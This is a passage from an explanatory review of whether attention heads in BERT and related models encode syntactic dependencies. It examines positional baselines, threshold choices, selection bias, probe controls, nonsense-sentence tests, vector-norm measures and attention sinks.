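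Researchers can also score only the long links, which a fixed-distance rule has little chance of finding. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) swapped words in a sentence for others that fit the same slot, then used the attention weights from these versions to parse the sentence. On subjects and verbs that are far apart, its recall (the share of correct links it found) was more than 70% higher than an earlier method's. Attention therefore holds more information about distant subjects than can be read from the weights for a single sentence. But this result compares two ways of reading attention, and because the method pools several versions of a sentence, it is weak evidence about what a head does with any one of them.

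### Ten per cent of what?

Even with a fixed baseline, researchers have to decide how far above it a head must score to count as syntactic. Voita and colleagues set explicit thresholds for the 48 encoder heads in each of their models, which they trained to translate English into Russian, German and French. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if its accuracy on at least one grammatical relation was "at least 10% higher" than the baseline. They measured accuracy against links from an automatic parser, so some of the "correct" answers will have been wrong.

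A 10% lead over the baseline could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline's score. The table gives the accuracy of the best head and of the baseline for two English-Russian models, followed by the lead on each reading. One model was trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and the other on film and television subtitles.

| Attention from → to | WMT: head / baseline | Lead in points | Relative lead | Subtitles: head / baseline | Lead in points | Relative lead |
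|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 10 | 29% | 77 / 45 | 32 | 71% |
| subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 17 | 49% | 70 / 45 | 25 | 56% |
| verb → object | 78 / 41 | 37 | 90% | 61 / 46 | 15 | 33% |
| object → verb | 73 / 41 | 32 | 78% | 84 / 46 | 38 | 83% |
| noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 2 | 3% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 10 | 14% | 81 / 80 | 1 | 1% |
| verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 2 | 4% | 38 / 33 | 5 | 15% |
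| adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 6 | 13% | 42 / 33 | 9 | 27% |

Nine of the 16 results pass if the rule means a lead of ten points, and 12 pass if it means a relative gain of 10%. All three that change are adverbial modifiers. In the WMT model, for example, the adverb-to-verb head scores 52 against a baseline of 46, a lead of six points or 13%. The relative rule is easier to meet because a tenth of the baseline can't be more than ten points. Two of the nine passes, the WMT model's verb-to-subject and adjective-to-noun heads, lead by exactly ten points, but the scores are rounded, so either lead could actually be slightly under ten.

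It's unclear from Voita and colleagues' paper which reading they used. The choice affects more than the table, because they later removed heads from the model and compared what happened to those with and without the label.

Neither reading accounts for how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. The WMT model's adjective and verb-to-subject heads both beat their baselines by ten points, but the adjective head (82 against 72) makes 36% fewer errors than its baseline, while the verb-to-subject head (45 against 35) makes 15% fewer.

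Whether a head passes also depends on the text. The verb-to-subject head barely passes in the WMT model and easily passes in the subtitles model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because subjects vary much more in subtitles. About 53% of them are in the first or second person, compared with 9% in WMT, so the model has to attend more to the subject to get the verb right. That is plausible, but the subtitles model was also trained on more than twice as many sentences, and subtitle sentences average 8 tokens, compared with 24 in WMT.

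### How much luck is in the best score

Reporting the best head for each relation inflates the scores, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose we score 144 heads in both directions, which gives 288 candidates, and each candidate has a true accuracy of 50%. With *n* test cases, the standard deviation of a candidate's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 200 cases, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so most candidates will score between 43% and 57%. But the highest of 288 independent draws from a bell curve is on average almost 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 60% even though no candidate is better than any other. If the baseline is 50%, this ten-point gain from chance is enough to pass the stricter reading of Voita and colleagues' rule. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation is half a point and the gain is only about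 1.4 points.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, but they aren't, because they all process the same sentences and many heads behave alike. If the 288 candidates were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the lift with 200 cases would be between six and seven points. The calculation also assumes that all candidates are equally good. If one head is truly much better than the rest, luck adds almost nothing to the top score. The ten points are therefore close to a worst case. They are far too small a lift to explain BERT's 47-point lead on direct objects, but they could matter a lot for a rare relation with a small lead.

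Clausal subjects, such as "railing against trade" in "railing against trade makes sense", are one example. Htut and colleagues' scores on this relation were 48.1% for BERT, 55.6% for the version that distinguishes capitals, 44.4% for RoBERTa, and 51.9% and 63.0% for two versions of BERT with further training. The positional baseline scored 25.9% and a BERT with random weights 22.2%. All seven scores are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were only 27 cases. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists exactly 27 clausal subjects in the English treebank that Htut and colleagues used.

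BERT's best head thus found 13 of the 27, and the baseline found 7. Htut and colleagues used the same 27 cases to choose that head from 384 and to score it. If all 384 heads were independent and truly no better than the baseline, the best of them would get about 14 right on average, so chance alone could produce BERT's 22-point lead. Most heads are probably worse than the baseline at finding clausal subjects, which makes such a lead less likely to arise by chance, but 27 cases are too few to tell whether it did.

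The gain on clausal subjects after training on a task about meaning is just as uncertain, since it is a difference of only four clauses, from 13 to 17. The same training raised accuracy on adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%. That improvement is easier to believe because adverbial clauses are much more common. Vigneaux and colleagues count 293 of them in one part of the Wall Street Journal treebank, compared with 15 clausal subjects.

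The obvious remedy is to choose and score heads on different sentences. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose theirs on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and scored them on the treebank that Htut and colleagues had used. Their best single head for objects, in a smaller BERT, reached 84.9%, almost the same as Htut and colleagues' 86.4%. For clausal subjects, the best single head reached only 31.0%, against a baseline of 20.0%. The head scores for clausal subjects are consistent with a total of 29 cases, perhaps because passive clauses were included. If the total was 29, the head found nine clausal subjects and the baseline about six.

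### One test for every kind of head

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, criticized the 10% rule as subjective. They also objected that researchers used a different measure for each kind of head, and that averages over many sentences hide how much a head's behaviour varies. They proposed a single score with a statistical test.

For each word, they list the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and call this list a sieve. For a direct-object head, the sieve of a verb is its object. For a local head, it is the tokens within a distance of about two. For a delimiter head, it is the special markers that BERT adds to the text. The score, called sieve bias, is

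$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention to the tokens in the sieve}}{\text{average attention to all tokens in the input}}$$

The weights add up to 1, so in an input of 20 tokens the denominator is 1/20. A head that gives 0.30 to a verb's object scores 6 for that verb, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

Pande and colleagues calculated the score on 1,000 inputs for each of four language tasks, using a BERT model fine-tuned on the task. They gave a head a role if its mean score was significantly above 3 at the 5% level. This is stricter than only requiring an average above 3, and they show one head that fails the test because its average is above 3 only due to a few inputs with very high scores. They chose 3 by rounding up the mean score over all heads and roles, which was about 2.8. They admit that the threshold is still subjective, but it is the same for every role.

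Pande and colleagues' main finding was that most syntactic heads were also local heads, 71% on average over the four tasks, with a range from 42% to 89%. Syntactic and local scores were strongly correlated, at 0.73 to 0.85. Subject heads often overlapped with heads that attend to following words, and object heads with heads that attend to preceding ones, as expected from English word order. Pande and colleagues explain that many grammatically related words are neighbours.

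Heads often had more than one role. About 73% of all heads were delimiter heads, often with other roles too, and only 9% had no role. When Pande and colleagues split the roles more finely, one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine. Syntactic heads were most common in layers 6 to 8, but they tended to have several other roles. A label like "the object head" therefore describes only a small part of such a head's behaviour.

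The test shows how common the overlap is, but it can't identify which heads are merely positional, because it only checks whether a head reliably gives extra attention to related words, not whether their position explains it. In inputs of 20 tokens, a head that always gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous word would score 18 when that word is the right one and close to 0 otherwise. If the previous word is right 40% of the time, the head's mean score would be about 7, and the test would count it as syntactic.

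The score also depends on the length of the input. When the sieve contains one token, a score of 3 requires 30% of the attention in a ten-token input but only 7.5% in a 40-token input, so a head can receive a syntactic label even if most of its attention goes to tokens outside the sieve. The number of tests is a smaller problem because only 1.8% of the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95, so correcting for the many heads and roles would probably change few labels.

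### Distance and the variety of parent words

Pande and colleagues show that position and grammar overlap, but not how much distance matters for each relation. The most detailed study of that question, by Vigneaux and colleagues (August 2026), examined the models' internal vectors rather than their attention heads.

Vigneaux and colleagues used structural probes, which learn to transform a model's word vectors so that the distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of links between the words in the parse tree. Joining the closest words then gives a predicted tree. For each of 42 relations, the researchers measured what share of the correct links the probe recovered. In BERT, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between linked words in the sentence, then levelled off. The same happened in four other models, including GPT-2 and the much larger decoder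 GPT-J.

They then fitted a formula to predict the probe's accuracy on each relation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.045 - 0.252\,m + 0.163\,s - 0.082\,H$$

Here *m* is the mean of the logarithm of the distance, *s* is its standard deviation, and *H* is the diversity of the relation's parent words. For BERT, these three numbers explain 74% of the variation between relations. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance in a relation lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The coefficient of *s* is positive because, for a given mean, a relation with more varied distances tends to have more of the very short links, which are easy to recover.

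The diversity measure is a form of entropy that takes similarity of meaning into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\, p(y)$$

Here *p(x)* is the share of the relation's parent words that are *x*, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of *x* and *y*, from 0 to 1. Eight equally common, completely unrelated parent words give a diversity of 3 bits, while eight near-synonyms give almost 0. Each extra bit of diversity lowers the predicted accuracy by about eight points. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

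This counts against the idea that the models represent each relation fully abstractly. A direct object has the same grammatical role whatever the verb, so a purely grammatical representation shouldn't get worse as the verbs become more varied. Vigneaux and colleagues suspect that attention heads are worse at linking dependents to parents when the parents lie in many different directions in the model's vector space. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet connected the probe results to the model's mechanisms.

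As a check, they repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa model trained on sentences with their words in random order. Distance had almost no effect in that model (the coefficient was −0.002), and the formula explained only about 20% of the variation. They conclude that the pattern does not come from the treebank or the scoring method. However, the probe recovered only 9% of the links in the shuffled model, compared with 82% in BERT, which weakens the comparison because there was little accuracy for distance to reduce.

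Distance affects some relations more than others. Complement clauses, as in "I think he left", have the widest range of distances, yet the probe's accuracy on them barely falls as the distance grows. Frequency does not explain the differences in accuracy between relations either. Adverbial clauses are among the probe's worst relations and passive auxiliaries among its best, though the two are about equally common.

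### Which relations survive

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose BERT heads using one set of sentences and scored them on another, so their scores for single heads are the best place to start. The table gives the score for the better direction of each relation. The last column shows the share of the baseline's errors that the head avoids, which is a fairer measure for relations with a high baseline.

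| Relation | Best single head (%) | Positional baseline (%) | Lead in points | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition and its noun | 83.0 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 73% |
| Object | 84.9 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 75% |
| Determiner | 95.2 | 56.5 | 38.7 | 89% |
| Complement clause | 60.4 | 34.8 | 25.6 | 39% |
| Auxiliary | 90.9 | 69.2 | 21.7 | 70% |
| Subject | 62.7 | 45.8 | 16.9 | 31% |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.0 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 26% |
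| Adjective | 90.6 | 78.3 | 12.3 | 57% |
| Clausal subject | 31.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14% |
| Noun compound | 83.2 | 75.8 | 7.4 | 31% |

The results for objects, determiners and prepositions hold up well. Their leads over the baseline are far too large to be explained by chance in picking the best head, and they recur in the larger BERT that Htut and colleagues tested. The translation models give the same result for objects, on either reading of the 10% rule. However, these heads have only beaten a baseline that uses a fixed distance. A rule such as "nearest verb to the left" or "next noun to the right" might do as well on objects and determiners. Until someone scores those rules on the same sentences, we can't rule out that the heads are combining word class with nearness.

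The evidence for subjects also holds up against the fixed-distance baseline, but less convincingly. In English, the lead over the baseline is moderate in most studies, and in Limisiewicz and colleagues' results part of it may come from their changes to the annotation to suit BERT. The evidence is stronger in Hindi, where the subject head that Ravishankar and colleagues found was far ahead of the best fixed distance. The evidence for complement clauses probably holds up as well. Their lead is larger, and nothing in the probe results suggests that they depend on short distances, though far fewer studies have looked at them.

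Auxiliaries are harder to classify, because the heads' lead over the fixed-distance baseline was over 20 points here and in the larger BERT but just under ten in Clark and colleagues' results. Whether adverbial modifiers pass depends on the model and on what "10% higher" means. For adjectives and noun compounds, position accounts for most of the heads' accuracy. A fixed distance finds more than 70% of them in most of these tests, and the heads' lead ranges from almost nothing to about 12 points. For clausal subjects, the lead is about three cases out of 29, which is no evidence that BERT has a head for them.

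## Controls for familiar word pairs and for trained probes

The other rival explanation for a syntax head's success is that the head has stored familiar word pairs. A head that links "drink" to "water" only because they often occur together would be right in "They drink water" but wrong in "They drink beer by the water". Because familiar pairs are often grammatically related, such a head could still find many direct objects in ordinary text. It could also easily beat a positional baseline, so that comparison can't rule out this explanation.

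### Breaking the grammar but keeping the words

Ma and colleagues looked for this problem in the attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa. They ranked the heads by two methods for each of five relations: subjects, objects, nominal modifiers, adverbial modifiers and coreference. The usual method uses the largest attention weights. The leave-one-out method hides the parent word and picks the word whose attention changes most. They ran each method with the plain weights and with a version that also counts the size of the vectors they multiply, which gave four rankings for each relation.

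They then built two control tasks:

- **Word substitution** changes the form of one word in the pair so that the sentence becomes ungrammatical. "Members introduced legislation", for example, becomes "members introduction legislation". The meaning hardly changes, but "members" no longer has a verb to be the subject of.
- **Label matching** pairs a parent word with a random, unrelated word in the same sentence and labels the pair as, say, verb and subject.

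Ma and colleagues lower a head's rank if it scores well on these false pairs. To see whether this helps, they tested the top five heads for each relation on held-out sentences. For one test set, they created rare word pairs by replacing the dependent with a word of the same part of speech that occurs with the parent word fewer than five times in English Wikipedia.

These results are for BERT, using plain attention weights. A head scores a hit if the right word is among its top three. In the last two rows, a hit is a false detection, so lower scores are better.

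| Test sentences | Heads chosen without controls (%) | Heads chosen with both controls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Rare word pairs | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Ungrammatical word form | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| Unrelated words | 18.2 | 10.2 |

On average across the four rankings, the controls reduced false detections by 11.7 points in BERT and 12.7 in RoBERTa. They also raised accuracy on rare pairs by 9.2 and 4.1 points, without lowering accuracy on normal sentences.

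The rare pairs are the best evidence on how much familiarity matters. Without controls, BERT's heads were about a quarter less accurate on rare pairs, and RoBERTa's were about a third less accurate (falling from 55.0% to 37.1%). So familiarity explains part of these heads' accuracy, but probably not most of it. The leave-one-out scores, however, rose on rare pairs, from 51.7% to 54.4% in BERT, which suggests that the two methods measure different things.

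Even with both controls, the chosen heads link the two words about as often in ungrammatical sentences as in grammatical ones. This seems to be stronger evidence against the claim that the heads compute syntax. But most readers would still take "members" as the subject in "members introduction legislation", and BERT may do something similar, so a link between the two words isn't obviously a mistake.

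Another weakness of label matching is that a random word from the sentence will seldom be a familiar partner of the verb. In a 25-word sentence, three random guesses would include any given word 12.5% of the time, so the 18.2% in the table was not far above chance to begin with.

### What this means for lists of syntax heads

Ma and colleagues also compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without controls, the correlations between reading off weights and leave-one-out were all below 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. With the controls, every one of these correlations rose, by between 0.10 and 0.79 in BERT and by between 0.14 and 0.53 in RoBERTa. Counting the size of the vectors made much less difference than changing the method. In BERT, rankings from the same method with and without vector size already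 had correlations of 0.61 to 0.99.

Better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. Ma and colleagues corrected all four rankings with the same control sentences, which may have made them more alike without making them more accurate.

The rankings also depended on the choice of test sentences. Ma and colleagues divided their data by sentence length, number of clauses and distance between the related words. Without controls, the correlations between rankings from different subsets ranged from 0.22 to 0.38. With both controls, they ranged from 0.75 to 0.96.

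This is a problem for published lists of syntax heads. Clark and colleagues, for example, built theirs directly from attention weights, with no control for familiar pairs. Their accuracy figures still validly measure what those heads do on that text, but another method or set of sentences might well have produced a different list, especially for relations where several heads have similar scores. Ma and colleagues report averages over five heads and five relations, so their results don't show whether BERT's best direct-object head would still rank first.

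### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers can read off attention weights without training anything, but many probes are classifiers trained on annotated sentences. Most of these probes take hidden states, the vectors a model passes from layer to layer, as input instead of attention weights. If a trained probe finds the right parent word, the hidden states may contain the grammar, or the probe may have learned it from the annotations.

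Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They give every word in the vocabulary a random rule and train the same probe to predict the results. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, each word gets one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. In the control for dependency relations, each word gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These rules contain no grammar, so the probe has to memorize the one for each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

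They tested this on hidden states from ELMo, a language model with an older design that has no attention heads.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parent word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The last probe learned the meaningless rules slightly better than the grammar, so its 92.3% score is weak evidence that ELMo represents dependency relations, even though it is higher than the simpler bilinear probe's.

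Smaller probes can be more selective. When Hewitt and Liang cut the tagging probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Considering selectivity can also change which of a model's layers looks better for tagging. The linear tagging probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

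*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these controls always give a word the same random label, whereas a word like "book" can be a noun or a verb, so the controls may be too easy and too unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a random tagging task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained model. The control score must therefore depend partly on the hidden states, probably on how easily a probe can recognize each word from them, and not just on the probe's capacity to memorize. This makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states than for measuring how much grammar a model has.

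The method is still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Ma and colleagues also tried a random control of this kind on attention heads. It raised the correlations between rankings from different subsets to 0.51–0.60, but their own controls raised them more.

### A probe trained on all of BERT's heads

Clark and colleagues also trained a probe, but theirs takes attention weights as input. It combines all 144 heads of BERT to estimate the probability that word *i* is the parent of word *j*:

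$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is head *k*'s attention weight from word *i* to word *j*. The probe learns two numbers per head, $w_k$ and $u_k$, one for each direction of attention. That makes 288 in all, and BERT stays fixed while they are learned.

In a second version, these numbers depend on the two words. The probe gets this information from GloVe, a set of word vectors that are the same in every sentence. For "the" and "cat", it can then rely mostly on the head that is good at determiners. Clark and colleagues compared both versions with three baselines:

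| System | Attachment score (UAS, %) |
|---|---|
| Attention and words | 77 |
| Attention only | 61 |
| Words and distance, no attention | 58 |
| Attention from a BERT with untrained weights, and words | 30 |
| Right-branching (always the next word) | 26 |

The attention-only probe doesn't take words as input, so it can't memorize facts about them. It scores 61%, compared with 34.5% for the best single head, which is good evidence that BERT's heads together contain far more information about sentence structure than any one head does.

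The untrained network is a check on the probe. It kept BERT's trained word and position vectors but had random weights everywhere else. With the same words and annotated sentences to learn from, the probe reached only 30% on this network. Most of the 77% must therefore depend on what BERT learned in training rather than on the probe or the architecture alone.

The baseline with words and distance is harder to dismiss. It is a small network that receives only the GloVe vectors of two words and the distance between them, the same information critics suspect the heads of using, and it scores 58%. BERT's attention without the words scores only three points higher. With the words it scores 77%, which is 19 points above the baseline and means 45% fewer errors. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the 77% alone might suggest.

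Clark and colleagues didn't run a control task on the second version, so we don't know how much it could memorize. They also said they wanted to find out what information the model had learned. They would consider a head that had learned a grammatical relation an important finding, even if the model didn't always use that head in a particular task.

### What a head could extract

The 77% describes the attention that BERT's heads produce. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) examines how much syntax a head *could* extract from the hidden states it receives. It proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component being studied. This avoids the argument over how complex a probe may be, because the model's design sets the limit.

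Their attentional probe works as follows. They run a sentence through a frozen model up to a certain layer and take the hidden states. They then train a new attention head on them, with its own query and key matrices of the usual size. The new head produces a weight $w_{ij}$ for each possible link, and the probability of a whole tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the total for all possible trees:

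$$q(\text{tree}) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all trees}} \prod_{(i,j)} w_{ij}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices to make the correct trees more probable.

Pimentel and colleagues measured the results in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely trees. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. A new head could extract 28.0 of these bits (90%) from layer 7 of a multilingual BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 25.5 from RoBERTa. It could also extract most of the information in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not from the hidden states of an untrained model.

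They then put the weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, and none of the heads came close to producing parse trees. The two results are compatible because the new head learned from annotated trees, whereas BERT's heads developed while the model was learning to fill in missing words, a task that doesn't require any single head to parse a sentence. The 28.0 bits are an estimate of the most that a head could extract from that layer. They are evidence that the hidden states contain the information in a form that a head can use.

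Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether the model uses it. They suggest that several heads might each extract a part, and cite Clark and colleagues' combined probe as partial support. Their check on the real heads may also be incomplete, because they describe BERT as having eight heads per layer, but the version they used has twelve.

### Nonsense sentences

Another way to rule out familiar word pairs is to test on sentences that don't contain any. Most studies that do this have examined hidden states, so they provide only indirect evidence about attention heads.

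Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a set of English sentences with made-up words, keeping the word endings and the sentence structure. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on the altered sentences. If the probes relied only on syntax, their scores should have stayed the same.

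With one probe, the UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only separate word vectors and positions. Maudslay and Cotterell scored the other, a structural probe, by the correlation between predicted and true distances in the parse tree. BERT's lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common links for a sentence of that length shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

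Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that such probes shouldn't be cited as evidence about syntax. They did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the problem may be that the probes had learned to rely on meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers didn't have enough made-up words for that. Using made-up words also removes more than familiar word pairs. "Blorts" could be a plural noun or a verb, and a model has no past experience of the word to help it decide.

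Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided this by using real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its parent and the same kinds of dependents. The resulting sentences are nonsensical but mostly grammatical. Native speakers accepted 78% of the English sentences, compared with 36% for an older method that ignored grammatical relations.

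The probe lost much less accuracy on these sentences. For multilingual BERT in English, the attachment score fell by 3.8 points, from 74.2% to 70.4%. Across five languages, the loss ranged from 3.2 points in Russian to 7.3 in Arabic. mGPT, a multilingual decoder, had larger losses of 5.5 points in English (from 58.9%) and 12.6 in Arabic. Arps and colleagues think this is because a decoder's hidden states contain information only about the words so far, which makes it harder to identify a parent that comes later.

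These numbers aren't directly comparable with Maudslay and Cotterell's because the probes and models differ, but they suggest that much of the earlier drop came from the strangeness of the made-up words rather than the loss of familiar pairs. The probe did worse when Arps and colleagues chose replacements by part of speech alone, which fits this explanation. In their main method, a noun that replaces an object must have been an object somewhere else, so a probe could still benefit from knowing which words tend to be objects.

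*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (August 2025) compared the effects of predictability and structure on hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The researchers trained structural probes on ordinary English and tested them on ordinary text and 80,000 generated sentences. Word predictability had almost no effect on accuracy in ordinary text. In the generated sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the parent word was more surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. Both effects were small compared with the effect of distance. Predictability isn't quite the same as the familiarity of a word pair, but if the probes relied heavily on familiar pairs, we would expect surprising words to reduce accuracy more than they did.

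Nearby nouns were a bigger problem. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes often linked "moves" to "cat", and they produced more wrong parses than correct ones. The probes made fewer mistakes when the two nouns differed in number, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". This suggests that the hidden states contain some information about agreement, which helps to rule out the wrong noun, but that nearness often outweighs it. The large BERT, which is an encoder, had somewhat less trouble with these sentences.

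Familiarity may matter more for some relations than for others. Vigneaux and colleagues found that structural probes did best on relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries. Performance on some of these relations was worse in the model trained on shuffled sentences, and the researchers suggest that models may learn them by recognizing common word sequences. Averaging over all relations, as the nonsense-word studies do, would hide such differences.

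## Whether an attention weight measures influence

A head could find every direct object, for purely grammatical reasons, without affecting what the model does with objects. To show that the head does have an effect, the standard argument needs Premise 3, that the weight a head gives to a word measures how much that word influences later computation. The basic objection to this premise is arithmetical.

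The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. How often a smaller weight contributes more than a larger one depends on how much the vectors' lengths vary in real models.

### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths in the smaller version of BERT, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. They wrote a head's output as a sum with one term per word:

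$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that the head receives for word *j*, and *f* applies the head's value matrix and then its output matrix. Their norm-based measure is the norm, or length, of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

In the average head, the standard deviation of the length of *f(x)* was 22% of the mean, so a typical vector's length was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average. Lengths varied much more in some heads, such as head 4 of layer 2, where the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

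For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the marker that separates passages, the correlation was −0.69, so the marker tended to get more weight when its vector was shorter. The marker at the start of the text (−0.34) and commas and full stops (−0.25) showed the same pattern more weakly. The new measure therefore changed the results for BERT mainly for these tokens, which receive very large weights in many layers but generally contribute little.

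Most grammatical links join ordinary words, so the correction should matter less for them. In the invented weights for "The dog buried a femur", "femur" gave 0.70 to "buried" and at most 0.05 to any other word, a gap too large for ordinary differences in vector length to reverse. But they could change the prediction for "dog", which gave 0.12 to "The" and 0.08 to "buried", its correct parent. If the vector for "The" is 0.78 times the average length and the vector for "buried" is 1.22 times the average, the contributions are 0.094 and 0.098, and the head's prediction changes from "The" to "buried".

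Vector lengths in BERT do tend to differ in that direction. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, excluding markers and punctuation, rarer words have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.69), while the attention weights depend much less on frequency (0.28). Attention to "the" or "of" therefore probably has less influence than the weights suggest, and attention to a verb has more. If anything, this should strengthen the case for object heads, in which a noun attends to its verb, and weaken the case for heads in which a noun attends to its preposition. The overall effect on lists of syntax heads seems modest, since Ma and colleagues got fairly similar rankings of BERT's heads when they used the same method with and without vector length.

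The norm-based measure also beat plain weights on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained models to translate German into English, then used the attention between the two languages to match words with their translations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the norm-based measure. The main reason was again a special token, the end-of-sentence marker, which tended to have a large weight but a short vector.

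A long vector can still have little influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds. The measure accounts for vector length, which attention maps leave out, but it still describes only the head's own output.

### Attention sinks

The separator token is the extreme case of large attention weights with little effect. It receives more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10. If the heads spread their attention evenly over a 128-token extract, its two separators would receive about 1.6%.

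Clark and colleagues considered whether the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If so, the separator should attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other separator. They also calculated gradients, which measure how much BERT's error in guessing masked words would change if one attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small.

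This supported their idea that attention to the separator is a "no-op", meaning that a head puts its weight there when its function doesn't apply. The vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured help explain the small gradients. A small change in a weight changes the head's output in proportion to the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, and the separator's vectors are short.

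*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models (which don't generate text strictly from left to right), puts the reasoning as an inequality:

$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a token with a value vector of length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 to tokens with value vectors of length 2, its output can't be longer than 0.29. If the first token were removed and the other weights rescaled to sum to 1, the output could be as long as 2.

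Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. In decoders the sink is usually the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually short key and value vectors. It attracts attention anyway because its key vector points in much the same direction as other tokens' queries.

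One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how a sink can work as an off switch. The head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe had the longest value vector in their example and the opening marker the shortest. The head therefore makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little change otherwise.

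A model may still need its sinks. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma's hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its words together too much. Clark and colleagues' small gradients are consistent with this. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in one weight with the others held fixed, whereas removing the sink sends all of its weight to other tokens. A sink contributes almost no information, but the weight on it still matters because it would otherwise go to real words.

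Some studies drop the markers before scoring a head. Rogers and colleagues doubted whether the remaining weights could support any conclusion if the markers matter to the model. The markers' short vectors partly resolve this doubt, since dropping a token that contributes almost nothing doesn't hide another source of information. But it does hide how active the head is. If one noun gives its verb a weight of 0.60 and another gives its verb 0.03, with nearly all the rest on the separator, both count as correct. When the verb vectors have similar lengths, the head transfers 20 times as much from the verb in the first case as in the second.

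Dropping the separator also discards useful information. Researchers could instead count attention to it as a prediction of "no link", which would let them penalize false positives. In BERT's best direct-object head, words other than nouns tend to attend to the separator, and this scoring would count that in the head's favour.

### Attention to a position is not attention to a word

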